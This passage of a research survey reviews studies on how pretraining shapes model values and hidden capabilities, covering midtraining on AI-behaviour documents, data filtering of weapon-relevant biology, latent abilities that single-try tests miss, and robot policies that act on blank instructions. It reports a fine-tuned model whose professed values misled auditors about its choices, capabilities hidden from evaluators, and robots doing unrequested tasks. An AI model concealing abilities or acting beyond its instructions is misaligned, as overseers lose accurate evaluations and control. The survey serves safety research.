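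When the model could reason before choosing, the documents gave it a moderate advantage, which reinforcement learning reduced only slightly. This version is closer to OpenAI's set-up, so the comparison is inconclusive. In its reasoning, the model often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

The missing safety training could also matter. In the original study, the documents changed the base models before any safety training, so safety training is not necessary for an effect on closely matched questions. But it might be necessary for the effect to carry over to chats and agent work, by connecting the well-behaved AIs in the documents to the assistant. Neither study can show this, because neither compared the same model with and without safety training.

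### How little it takes to override a prior

The ship experiment also shows how strongly a prior can affect behaviour when later data are ambiguous. Baines and colleagues trained models of up to 110 billion parameters, some on documents about dispatchers who followed the charter and others on documents about dispatchers who chose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the largest model of each kind on 8,192 examples in which both rules picked the same crew. In later cases where the rules picked different crews, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the model trained on price documents chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

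The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that contradicted the documents. The first model followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, down from 90 per cent, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent. Each set of documents totalled 190 million tokens.

Under Bayes' rule, only the contradictory examples change the odds, so this is less surprising than it looks from the token counts. Suppose the odds start at nine to one for the charter, and each contradictory example is ten times as probable under the price rule. Two such examples move the odds to about eleven to one against the charter. In practice, the contradictory examples may be a few careless ones in a large fine-tuning set.

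The model that had switched to choosing by price retained its knowledge of the charter, and its answers still expressed a preference for following rules over making profits about as often as those of the model that had not switched. Asking about its values would therefore have misled an auditor about how it made choices.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in fine-tuning. This time, the fine-tuning examples clearly followed the charter but used only five of its seven clauses. Charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model, and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses in general terms instead of giving worked examples. In a separate experiment with an invented version of Python, fine-tuning on half of the rules made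 models less likely to use the other half.

These results suggest that a developer cannot rely on midtraining alone to fill the gaps in post-training. The experiments mostly used one training run per condition, and companies may have better unpublished recipes. But the method was weak on behaviour that nobody has demonstrated, which is where it is supposed to help.

### Values added from the start of pretraining

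In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested whether values last better when a model learns them from the start of training. From 500 billion tokens of text, they selected about 10 per cent of the documents, half of that text harmful and half harmless. Into each document they inserted a first-person comment, written by another AI model, that judged the preceding text by a written constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added about half a per cent to the training data. Post-training then taught the assistant to speak as the character in the comments.

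The main comparison was between a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the comments throughout pretraining and one trained on them only in midtraining. Both had the same comments and post-training, so the comparison isolates the effect of timing much better than most. The team also trained a model with no comments and one that did not learn from the harmful documents.

The early version followed the constitution more closely and chose risky actions less often in moral dilemmas that its training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. On the dilemmas, the early version outperformed the late one by 19 percentage points and the model with no comments by 18, so adding comments only in midtraining brought no benefit here.

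In a smaller pair of models, with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, the early version led the late one by only about 4 points. On the harder questions about the constitution, the early version's lead grew from about 7 points in the smaller pair to 14 in the larger. The early advantage may increase with scale, but two sizes with one run each are weak evidence of a trend. The models were also too weak to answer the dilemmas reliably in free text, so the team compared the probabilities they assigned to the two options.

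Early comments were no better than late ones at making models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Refusing a harmful request and weighing values in a dilemma seem to depend on training in different ways.

The gain on the dilemmas also depended on post-training that matched the character. When Minder and colleagues kept the same prompts but used ordinary answers from existing datasets, the early version lost most of its advantage on the dilemmas. They call the missing step persona binding, in which post-training attaches the assistant to a character that pretraining already supplied. This may be another reason for OpenAI's weak results, since its post-training on mathematics and code did nothing to connect the assistant to the AIs in the documents.

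Another experiment shows directly that the final model can inherit behaviour from pretraining. The team chose an article of the constitution, removed every post-training example that cited it, and then asked the finished model questions where it was relevant. Across five articles, the early version still cited the missing article at 21 per cent of its usual rate on average, while the model without comments never did. Post-training had taught the assistant to cite articles, but its knowledge of the missing one came from pretraining. This behaviour was welcome, but an unwelcome habit might carry over from pretraining in the same way.

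Further training on 60,000 examples from chemistry education weakened the values of every version, though the versions trained early kept their lead. It also raised compliance with plainly harmful requests from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and early training gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 per cent. Tice and colleagues' models had stayed stable under much longer training on harmless data, but their test measured which action a model preferred, not whether it would refuse a request.

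### Does earlier mean better?

The studies disagree about timing. Tice and colleagues found that good examples had the largest effect on base models when they came last, but that early and late versions were about equally good after post-training. Minder and colleagues found a large advantage for starting early, at least on values. Differences between the tests may explain this. A model that has just finished training on documents about a situation should do well on questions about that situation, whereas no training document matches the drug-trial dilemma.

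*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that the best time to introduce safety material depends on how developers generate text with the model. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the material at the start, after 20 per cent of training or after 60 per cent. It included refusals and harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger. With ordinary text generation, the base models given the material from 20 or 60 per cent were the safest. Introducing it at the start worked best with a method that drops a continuation when the model predicts a warning tag.

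Starting earlier also gave the model more safety material in total, so the experiment does not isolate timing. But extra material can't explain why starting later sometimes worked better. In the same study, the least safe base model under ordinary generation was one trained only on safe text, without the rewritten harmful pages. This fits Tice and colleagues' odd finding that early examples of bad AIs led to a better assistant. Removing everything unpleasant from the pretraining data is therefore a doubtful way to produce a well-behaved model.

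### Leaving a subject out

Removal works better for knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without documents on areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. They compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one later given circuit breaking, post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject.

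Circuit breaking and data filtering both lowered scores on the subject and left general abilities almost untouched. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more on multiple-choice questions. Filtering lowered them slightly more when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that test. These scores alone give little reason to prefer either method.

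When the team further trained the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to the subject, the effect of circuit breaking soon wore off, while the filtered models still lacked knowledge of it. Filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps (about 300 million tokens) of training on text about the subject itself, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods had withstood. Circuit breaking therefore seems to act much like the wrappers in small networks.

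This evidence matters for the competence reading because filtering reduces what a model can do in situations nobody has examined, while suppression may only hide the ability. But filtered models keep their general ability to read and reason, and they answered well when given a passage containing the answer. If a developer tests a filtered model alone and then releases it with a search tool, the released system is more capable than the one tested.

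A model that knows nothing about a subject might still do well on a multiple-choice test of it. On the original set of four-option questions, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, while random guessing would score 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppression during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters. A filter first removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20 per cent of the tokens. Ordinary training on the rest lowers the prediction error ℓ, but after every 50 steps the researchers took one step that raised the error on some of the removed documents. In simplified form, the extra step is

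θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(medical text),

where θ stands for the model's weights, η is the learning rate and c sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training has a minus sign in place of the plus.

They then measured how much medical text a model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering followed by a standard suppression method. After suppression during pretraining, it needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. For the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, the ratio was only about 3. General ability fell only slightly, though the models also became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine that they were supposed to keep.

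In absolute terms this is weak protection, since 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of what the model saw in pretraining. Filtering alone lasted much longer in *Deep Ignorance*, through 300 million tokens, but the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialist questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper. A model can probably improve at prediction quickly by picking up the vocabulary and style, long before it has learned many facts. Glarou and Jaggi also used smaller models with less training, so the unfiltered model that the filtered ones had to match was not very good at medicine.

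Removing documents from the pretraining data works for biology but does much less to prevent bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a small set of documents, so a model that never sees them can't learn it. A tendency to be rude or to go along with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost any text about people. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results for text about AI, where removing documents reduced misalignment much less than adding good examples did. With either method, the developer has to know in advance which subject to remove or which behaviour to demonstrate.

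## How much can a model do that its tests did not show?

Leaving a subject out of the pretraining data limits what a model can do with it. Developers have to test the model to find out what it can do with the subjects that remain, and an ordinary test gives it one try at each problem. A language model's output is partly random, so a model that fails a problem once may solve it on another try. A single try can therefore miss a latent capability, which is something the model can do that ordinary tests have not shown.

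### From one try to many

Researchers allow for this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If the model solves a particular problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of success on each try, it has about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 tries.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 problems. The first always solves the same five problems and no others, while the second has a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem on each try. Both score about 5 per cent with one try per problem. With 64 tries per problem, the first still solves five and the second solves about 96.

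The difference matters most when someone can check results easily. A student who needs one reliable answer gets little from the erratic model, but an attacker who can run one break-in program after another needs only one that works.

Repeated failure is weak evidence too, since a test can easily miss a rare output. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

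### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring them out?

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. If it mostly improves reliability, base models can already do much that their ordinary scores don't show.

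Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when given one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries.

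When k is large, a model has many chances to guess the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level questions it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. For the hardest competition problems, they found one for five of six. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all. Wu and colleagues' count of 48 problems gained and 175 lost fits this conclusion. In distillation, by contrast, a stronger teacher could pass on reasoning that the student had not produced before.

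A small test by Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, suggests the same. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen3-14B scored 2.1 points higher on a single try, but its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. With only 30 problems, that is a drop from 20 solved to 19, which could easily be chance. The trained model also failed all ten problems that the base model never solved, which is stronger evidence. However, its score on a competition test in its reasoning mode fell from 0.458 to 0.222, so the training may have damaged some abilities as well as concentrating the model on others. Verma did not test much longer and more varied training, which other researchers say does extend a model's abilities.

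On the other side, *KARL* (2026), from the data company Databricks, describes an agent that searches document collections. After three rounds of reinforcement learning on writing biomedical reports, the agent's best score in two tries, averaged across questions, was higher than its base model's best in sixteen. *KARL* presents this as the agent solving problems that the base model could not. But reports can earn partial credit, so a higher average doesn't show that there was any question the base model couldn't answer.

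The comparison also stopped at 16 tries, and Yue and colleagues' base models often needed far more to catch up. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) stopped at 16 tries too, and over that range its trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a wide lead, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank.

*KARL* has a second piece of evidence, from an agent trained on hard search questions. Of the questions that the base model had failed 16 times out of 16, the trained agent solved 37.2 per cent at least some of the time, although the team had left these questions out of the training. Some of this could be chance. A model that solves a question 2 per cent of the time has a 72 per cent chance of failing 16 tries in a row, and then a 28 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16 without further training. But chance should also have lowered the results on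 questions that the base model had always solved, and only 6.4 per cent of those got worse. The agent clearly improved, but it is still uncertain whether it could now do something that the base model could not do at all.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, looked for an explanation in the training that comes before reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model themselves, so they knew its whole training history. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the fine-tuned model had already seen solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning refined those and was less likely to produce others.

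This can't fully explain the earlier result, because Yue and colleagues also trained their mathematics models from base models with no fine-tuning in between, and the base models still overtook them. Their comparisons went well beyond 32 tries, which may account for part of the difference. Their base models had also had much more pretraining than a small model trained on 50 billion tokens, so more of the skills they showed after further training were probably ones they already had.

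### What a model can reach

Whether post-training creates abilities or only elicits them is partly a question of definition. A base model gives almost every text some probability, so no training could create an ability in the strict sense. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a more practical test based on what a model can produce with limited sampling, search and training. They call this set of behaviours the model's accessible support. On their definition, elicitation makes behaviours in the set more reliable, while creation adds new ones to it.

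Whether an ability counts as new depends on how many tries the model gets. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries and a 98 per cent chance in 200. An experimenter who stops at ten would probably say that later training had created the ability, while one who goes on to 200 would say that the training had brought out an ability the model already had. Li and Liu also describe behaviours behind a barrier, which a model can reach only through a series of unlikely steps. More sampling helps little with these, but tools or a search procedure might help more.

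Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, put the idea into mathematics. Their "coverage" concerns the probability that a model gives to good answers, not the number of situations that developers have tested. Let q be a source of good answers and p the model. For a problem x and an answer y drawn from the source, they define

Cov(N) = Pr[q(y | x) / p(y | x) ≥ N].

This is the share of good answers that the model writes at least N times less often than the source does, so lower is better. If the source always gives the same proof and the model writes that proof once in 1,000 tries, the ratio is 1,000, so the proof counts as missing at N = 64 but as covered at N = 2,000.

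Chen and colleagues prove that when someone takes the best of roughly N tries, the model falls short of the source by about Cov(N). Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for this kind of repeated sampling to work. They think reinforcement learning also needs some form of coverage, but say this connection is less well understood.

The theory helps explain why pretraining leaves so much ability hidden. Chen and colleagues prove that learning to predict text tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the average prediction error. A pretrained model can therefore give a small but usable probability to a vast number of good answers that it seldom writes on the first try. Developers can't easily detect this from their usual measurements. On a graph reasoning task, the average error kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. They also can't normally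 calculate coverage itself, because they don't know the source's probabilities.

### Changing the prior and the reward

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the principle on a task simple enough to measure exactly. A model had to produce a particular line from a film and received a reward only if it got the whole line right.

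| Model | Produced the line before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Small differences between the models at the start became large ones, because a model that never produces the line never earns a reward. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, learned nothing. After the researchers fine-tuned it to produce the line 42.8 per cent of the time, the same reinforcement learning raised that rate to 100 per cent.

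A version of Qwen2.5-7B solved a certain competition problem 3.9 per cent of the time. Training with a reward for the right final answer raised this to 10.2 per cent. When Clay and colleagues changed the reward to also give credit for each of five steps towards the solution, training raised it to 92.2 per cent. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new behaviour if the reward is detailed enough.

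The result is weaker evidence than it looks that training created a new ability. Before any training, the model succeeded in 3.9 per cent of tries, which gave it about a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 tries. The detailed reward also revealed much of the solution, since someone had to know the five steps to reward them. In another version of the experiment, the researchers first trained the model away from the right answer until it never gave it. Neither reward then led to any correct answers in testing, although the detailed one taught the model some of the steps.

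The experiment shows how misleading a training result can be. Someone who saw only the rise from 3.9 to 10.2 per cent might have concluded that the model was close to its limit.

### Training on random rewards

A model that already has an ability may improve at it without any information about which answers are right. Earlier experiments had found that some models got better at mathematics when they were rewarded at random. Clay and colleagues' explanation is that random rewards fall most often on the kinds of answer the model already produces most often. If all the training questions are alike, those kinds of answer become even more common, and the model's score can rise if they were good ones.

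Their experiments support this only in part. Training with random rewards on 100 mathematics questions improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with a strong mathematical prior. When the training used 10,000 varied chat prompts instead, the model gained little on one mathematics test and got worse on another. When they trained a version of OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics questions, its score on school mathematics fell from 86 to about 32 per cent, while its general knowledge hardly changed. OLMo 3 was already right most of the time before this training, so high initial accuracy is not enough to make random rewards helpful.

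Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ruled out some other simple explanations. Models also improved on newly generated arithmetic problems, so the gains did not depend on having seen the test questions in pretraining. To check whether better models improve because more of their randomly rewarded answers are correct, the researchers took two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, and trained both on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since both learned from the same material, the difference must have come from the models themselves.

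The instructions mattered as well. The team replaced the arithmetic questions with strings of random tokens but kept the request to solve a maths problem step by step. In the best of 32 runs, the model's score on real questions rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the request, no run got above 23 per cent. The request was apparently enough to prompt a way of working that training could then strengthen.

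Mao and colleagues used random rewards to test for dormant ability. When a model improves after training on correct answers, researchers can't tell how much it already knew and how much the training taught it. Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about which answers are right, so an average gain must draw on something already in the model or the prompt.

They applied the probe to OLMo 2 at different points in its training. After 34 billion tokens, the model hardly improved, whether it was rewarded for correct answers or at random. After 3,896 billion, it solved only 2.5 per cent of the arithmetic problems before any rewards, but rewards for correct answers raised its score by 79.5 points on average, compared with 4.3 for random rewards. After another 5 billion tokens of more focused training, it solved 13.5 per cent before any rewards, and random rewards added 26.8 points on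 average, mostly because four of the eight runs did extremely well.

These results bear directly on the competence reading, because the amount of pretraining changed while the model's architecture and the test stayed the same. In one comparison, two versions of the model both scored 3.5 per cent. After the same training with correct rewards, one version's best run reached 8.5 per cent and the other's reached 55 per cent. A developer who had seen only the first scores would have thought the two versions equally capable.

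Training with random rewards is an unreliable practical test for dormant ability. Across twelve versions of the model from the later stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. A large average gain is therefore good evidence of dormant ability, but a failure to improve is very weak evidence that the ability is absent. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may learn something shallow, such as a more dependable way of writing out answers. Even a shallow change matters to someone worried about what a model can do if it turns a rare success into a common one.

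### Facts that a model half knows

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where answers are easy to check. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) found a similar pattern in biology. The Gene Ontology is a standard vocabulary for what genes do and gives each term a code, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the code of each term 50 times and counted the term as latent knowledge if the model was right at least once. The codes have seven digits, so lucky guesses should be rare.

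They then fine-tuned the model on 400 terms and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong at the start. The model got only 22 of these (5.8 per cent) right at any point in the training, and nearly all of the 22 were among the roughly 40 terms that it had half known. Averaged over the training, half-known terms became correct at almost 14 times the rate of other terms (hazard ratio 13.67), after allowing for how common the terms and codes were in the medical literature. The estimate is rough because so few terms became correct, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 43.

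Fine-tuning did not include these 22 codes, so a test limited to the training terms would have missed the change, along with most of the losses. Of 43 terms that the model knew at the start, it later got 24 wrong at some point, and terms left out of the training were much more likely to be among them. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found no sign that latent knowledge protected a fact from being lost.

### Abilities found after release

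Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, through better prompts, tools or further training. An elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a first test and what it does after elicitation. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) measured some of these gaps in Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024. Their tasks included judging whether a maths solution was correct and whether a claim was true. Even with a carefully prepared prompt, the base models often did no better than guessing.

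The researchers then had the models label the examples themselves. Their method looks for a set of labels that maximises

α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single idea the model understands. The other term rules out sets that contradict themselves, for instance by marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and usually keeps a change if it improves the score.

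Fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on the correct ones, for maths solutions and for true and false claims. The fine-tuned models also beat the chat versions, which had been through extensive post-training. In June 2025, 14 months after the release, researchers had shown, without giving the base models any correct labels, that these models could make judgements that ordinary prompting had not brought out.

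In another task, the models had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. They reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 60 per cent for a small group of human judges. This ability could have unwelcome uses, and no one had to teach it to the models deliberately.

The method brings out only ideas that a model already connects with the task. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. This failure suggests that the other gains came from the models and not from a leak of the correct labels.

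Mao and colleagues' work on OLMo 2 is a later case. The model dates from November 2024, according to its full name, OLMo-2-1124-7B, and they published their results in September 2026. For almost two years, anyone could have downloaded a version that failed nearly all of these arithmetic problems and trained it to solve most of them in 500 steps.

Neither discovery involved a dangerous ability, and both were made in openly available models that outsiders could retrain. They support the competence reading much more than the harm reading. They are also weak evidence of how often such gaps occur, because researchers chose tasks where they hoped to find one.

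Gaps in commercial models are harder to measure, partly because testers often leave out how they ran the model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. It cites work by the evaluation organisation METR in which differences in elicitation had a much larger effect on some agent tasks than differences between model versions. Small shortfalls can also add up. If nine choices, such as the prompt, the tools and the time allowed for reasoning, each independently reduce a model's performance by 5 per cent, only 63 per cent of it is left.

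Only 21.2 per cent of the full texts of papers on models with a reasoning mode stated whether the testers had turned it on. When a paper omits this and reports that a model failed, a reader can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the testers had left the reasoning mode off.

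## What do robots and planning agents inherit from demonstrations and world models?

Many robots now run on networks that began as models of images and text, and developers often train or test these robots inside world models. Both practices can help a robot act sensibly in places where nobody has tried it, but they can also give it behaviour that nobody chose. A robot's mistakes are movements, so nobody can review them before they take effect.

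### How developers build a vision-language-action policy

A policy is the part of a robot's software that chooses its actions. A vision-language-action policy takes camera images, a written instruction and often the positions of the robot's joints, and returns movement commands. In the usual design, as described in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), one network turns the images into a form that a language model can process, the language model combines them with the instruction, and a third component converts the result into commands.

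Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns from images and text on the web what a cup looks like and what "put the cup on the shelf" means, but it controls no robot. Developers then fine-tune it to imitate demonstrations, which people often record by steering a robot remotely. One widely used collection has about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot. Imitation minimises

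−Σ log π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l),

where l is the instruction, o≤ₜ is everything the robot has observed up to step t, and aₜ is the demonstrator's action. π is the probability that the policy gives to that action, and the sum runs over every step of every demonstration.

Some developers combine the stages. Google's RT-2, for example, treated robot actions as extra words and learned from web data and demonstrations together.

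Every term in the sum needs a recorded action, so the sum has no term for a blank instruction, an impossible request or a child walking up to the robot unless someone recorded a matching demonstration. Some of these situations are too dangerous to record. The web data may include all of them in words and pictures, but not how this robot should move in response. A network might therefore be able to describe a danger without having learned to avoid it.

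### Robots that act without an instruction

Demonstrations nearly always show a robot doing a task. Each one starts with an instruction and ends when the robot has finished, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. A policy trained this way has no examples of waiting in its training data.

In October 2026, Jang, Choi and colleagues tested the consequences in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. They ran six policies in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. Each condition used the same 200 starting scenes and random seeds, so only the instruction changed. A robot counted as staying still if its arm moved less than 5 centimetres, touched nothing and completed no task.

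When the instruction was blank, each of the six policies moved in all 200 of its episodes. Five often completed a task nobody had requested.

| Policy | Did the task it was given | Completed some task, blank instruction | Completed some task, "do something" |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by the team | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% |
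| GR00T N1.7, official version | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |

SmolVLA completed almost nothing, but with a blank instruction it reached for the stove and touched it first in 198 episodes.

The standard score would have hidden most of this, because it records only whether the robot did the task assigned to the scene. With a blank instruction, the team's own GR00T policy completed one of the ten tasks in 63 per cent of episodes but did the assigned task in only 6.5 per cent, so the score alone would suggest that the robot rarely does anything.

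The two GR00T policies used the instruction to choose which task to do. When the team gave them the instruction for a different task in the same scene, they did that task in 92 and 96 per cent of episodes. But when the instruction was impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese", they still always started moving, and completed some other task in 61 and 73 per cent of episodes.

Without a usable instruction, all six policies still moved, and each did one task most often. Three mostly put a bowl on a plate, while the official GR00T policy mostly put it on top of a cabinet. The scenes were identical, so this difference must have come from the policies and their training.

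Pretraining may not have caused that habit. A policy trained from scratch on the same demonstrations would also have had no examples of waiting, and Jang and colleagues did not test one. The results are most relevant to the competence reading, because these robots skilfully completed whole tasks in a situation absent from their training and standard tests. They provide little evidence about harm, because the experiment included no hazardous tasks and no real robot.

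The team also tried three remedies. One was to add "if no task is given do not move" to the start of the instruction. This stopped none of the policies, and three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before. It also cut SmolVLA's success on ordinary instructions from 75.5 to 1 per cent.

A second remedy compared the first movements a policy planned for the given instruction with those it planned for a blank one, and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. This worked well for five policies, but for π0.5 it blocked 22 per cent of genuine instructions and let the robot act in 34 per cent of episodes with the instruction "xxx".

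As a last remedy, the team replaced about 15 per cent of the instructions in the fine-tuning data with blanks, vague sentences or random letters, and trained the policy to hold still when given one. Three policies trained this way completed no tasks in 1,800 episodes with a blank or meaningless instruction, although their arms often drifted. But when an instruction named an object that wasn't there, they still completed some task in 66 to 70 per cent of episodes, compared with 63.5 per cent without the extra training. They had learned to recognise instructions that don't look like tasks, but not to check whether a task was possible. Claude's training on look-alike scenes had a similar weakness.

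### Collisions and stereotypes

Demonstrations can also fail to teach a robot what to avoid. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a policy called π0 on 300 expert demonstrations of putting fruit and balls in a box. The robot frequently hit the table in the easiest task and often knocked over obstacles in the harder ones.

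The team then added a layer of ordinary engineering between the policy and the robot. It calculates the arm's distance from the table and each obstacle, and alters any command that would cause a collision. With this layer, the robot completed its tasks without breaking the safety limits. The average time per task rose only from 23 to 25 seconds, though the robot succeeded less often on the hardest task.

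The layer is itself a strong prior, because engineers fix it before the robot sees any task data. Unlike a pretrained network, it consists of rules that people can read and check. A stronger prior can therefore reduce harm in untested situations. But this one covers only hazards that someone can describe as shapes and distances, and the researchers drew the boxes around the obstacles themselves.

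Social stereotypes are harder to describe this way. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Hundt, Agnew and colleagues gave a simulated robot blocks bearing photographs of faces and told it, for example, to put the criminal in a box. The robot used CLIP to match words with pictures, and its choices reflected stereotypes about race and gender. A face is not evidence of a crime, so the robot should have done nothing.

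Later work has looked for more kinds of bias. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tests language models for bias and safety on tasks that a robot might do around people. It also reviews audits which found that the software robots use to detect people was more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. A robot that fails to detect someone can injure them without any biased instruction. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) varied the colour of objects and the camera angle across 2,127 tasks and found that both affected how robot agents performed. A test with only one colour and one camera angle would miss this non-social bias.

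Most of this evidence concerns a robot's components. It doesn't show how much social bias remains after a policy has learned from demonstrations. That training can erase much of what a network learned from the web.

### Skills that carry over from web data

Developers trained early general-purpose robot agents from scratch. *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (2025) explains that most now start from a model already trained on images and language, so that the robot can benefit from what that model has learned.

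Training on web data improved robot policies in some tests but not all. *π0.5* (2025) describes training one of the policies from the kitchen experiment with and without web data. Without it, the policy was significantly worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object, but in another experiment the difference was not statistically significant. *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) also reports that training on web data and demonstrations together helped a robot handle new objects and understand new concepts.

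*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (2026) finds that adding varied image-and-text data and data from other robots substantially improved performance on unseen tasks and in changed conditions, but made no difference in familiar cases. The theorem for linear models predicts the same pattern. A developer who tested only familiar cases would miss both the benefits of the added data and any faults that came with it.

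Fine-tuning can also destroy the benefits. According to *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026), training on robot demonstrations makes models largely lose their original image and language abilities. *Actions as Language* (2025) reduces this loss by making the robot's actions look more like the pretraining text, and reports better performance in new situations on real robots. Further robot training seems to do less damage. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that policies with robot pretraining forget surprisingly little when they learn more tasks. These findings are compatible because switching from captions to motor commands is a larger change than switching between robot tasks.

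Methods that preserve web knowledge may preserve stereotypes too, so developers who use them have more reason to test for inherited bias.

### Exploiting the errors of a world model

An agent that plans with a world model, or trains inside one by trial and error, is in effect looking for the plan a that maximises

V(a) + e(a),

where V(a) is the plan's real value and e(a) is the error in the model's prediction. The search favours good plans, but it also favours bad plans that the model greatly overrates.

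Suppose a robot has 1,001 plans for lifting a box. One is a careful grasp that works 80 per cent of the time, as its world model correctly predicts. The other 1,000 never work. The model correctly predicts that 990 of them will fail, but gives the remaining ten a 95 per cent chance of success. Its predictions are accurate for 99 per cent of the plans, yet a robot that compares them all and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of success will choose one of those ten and fail.

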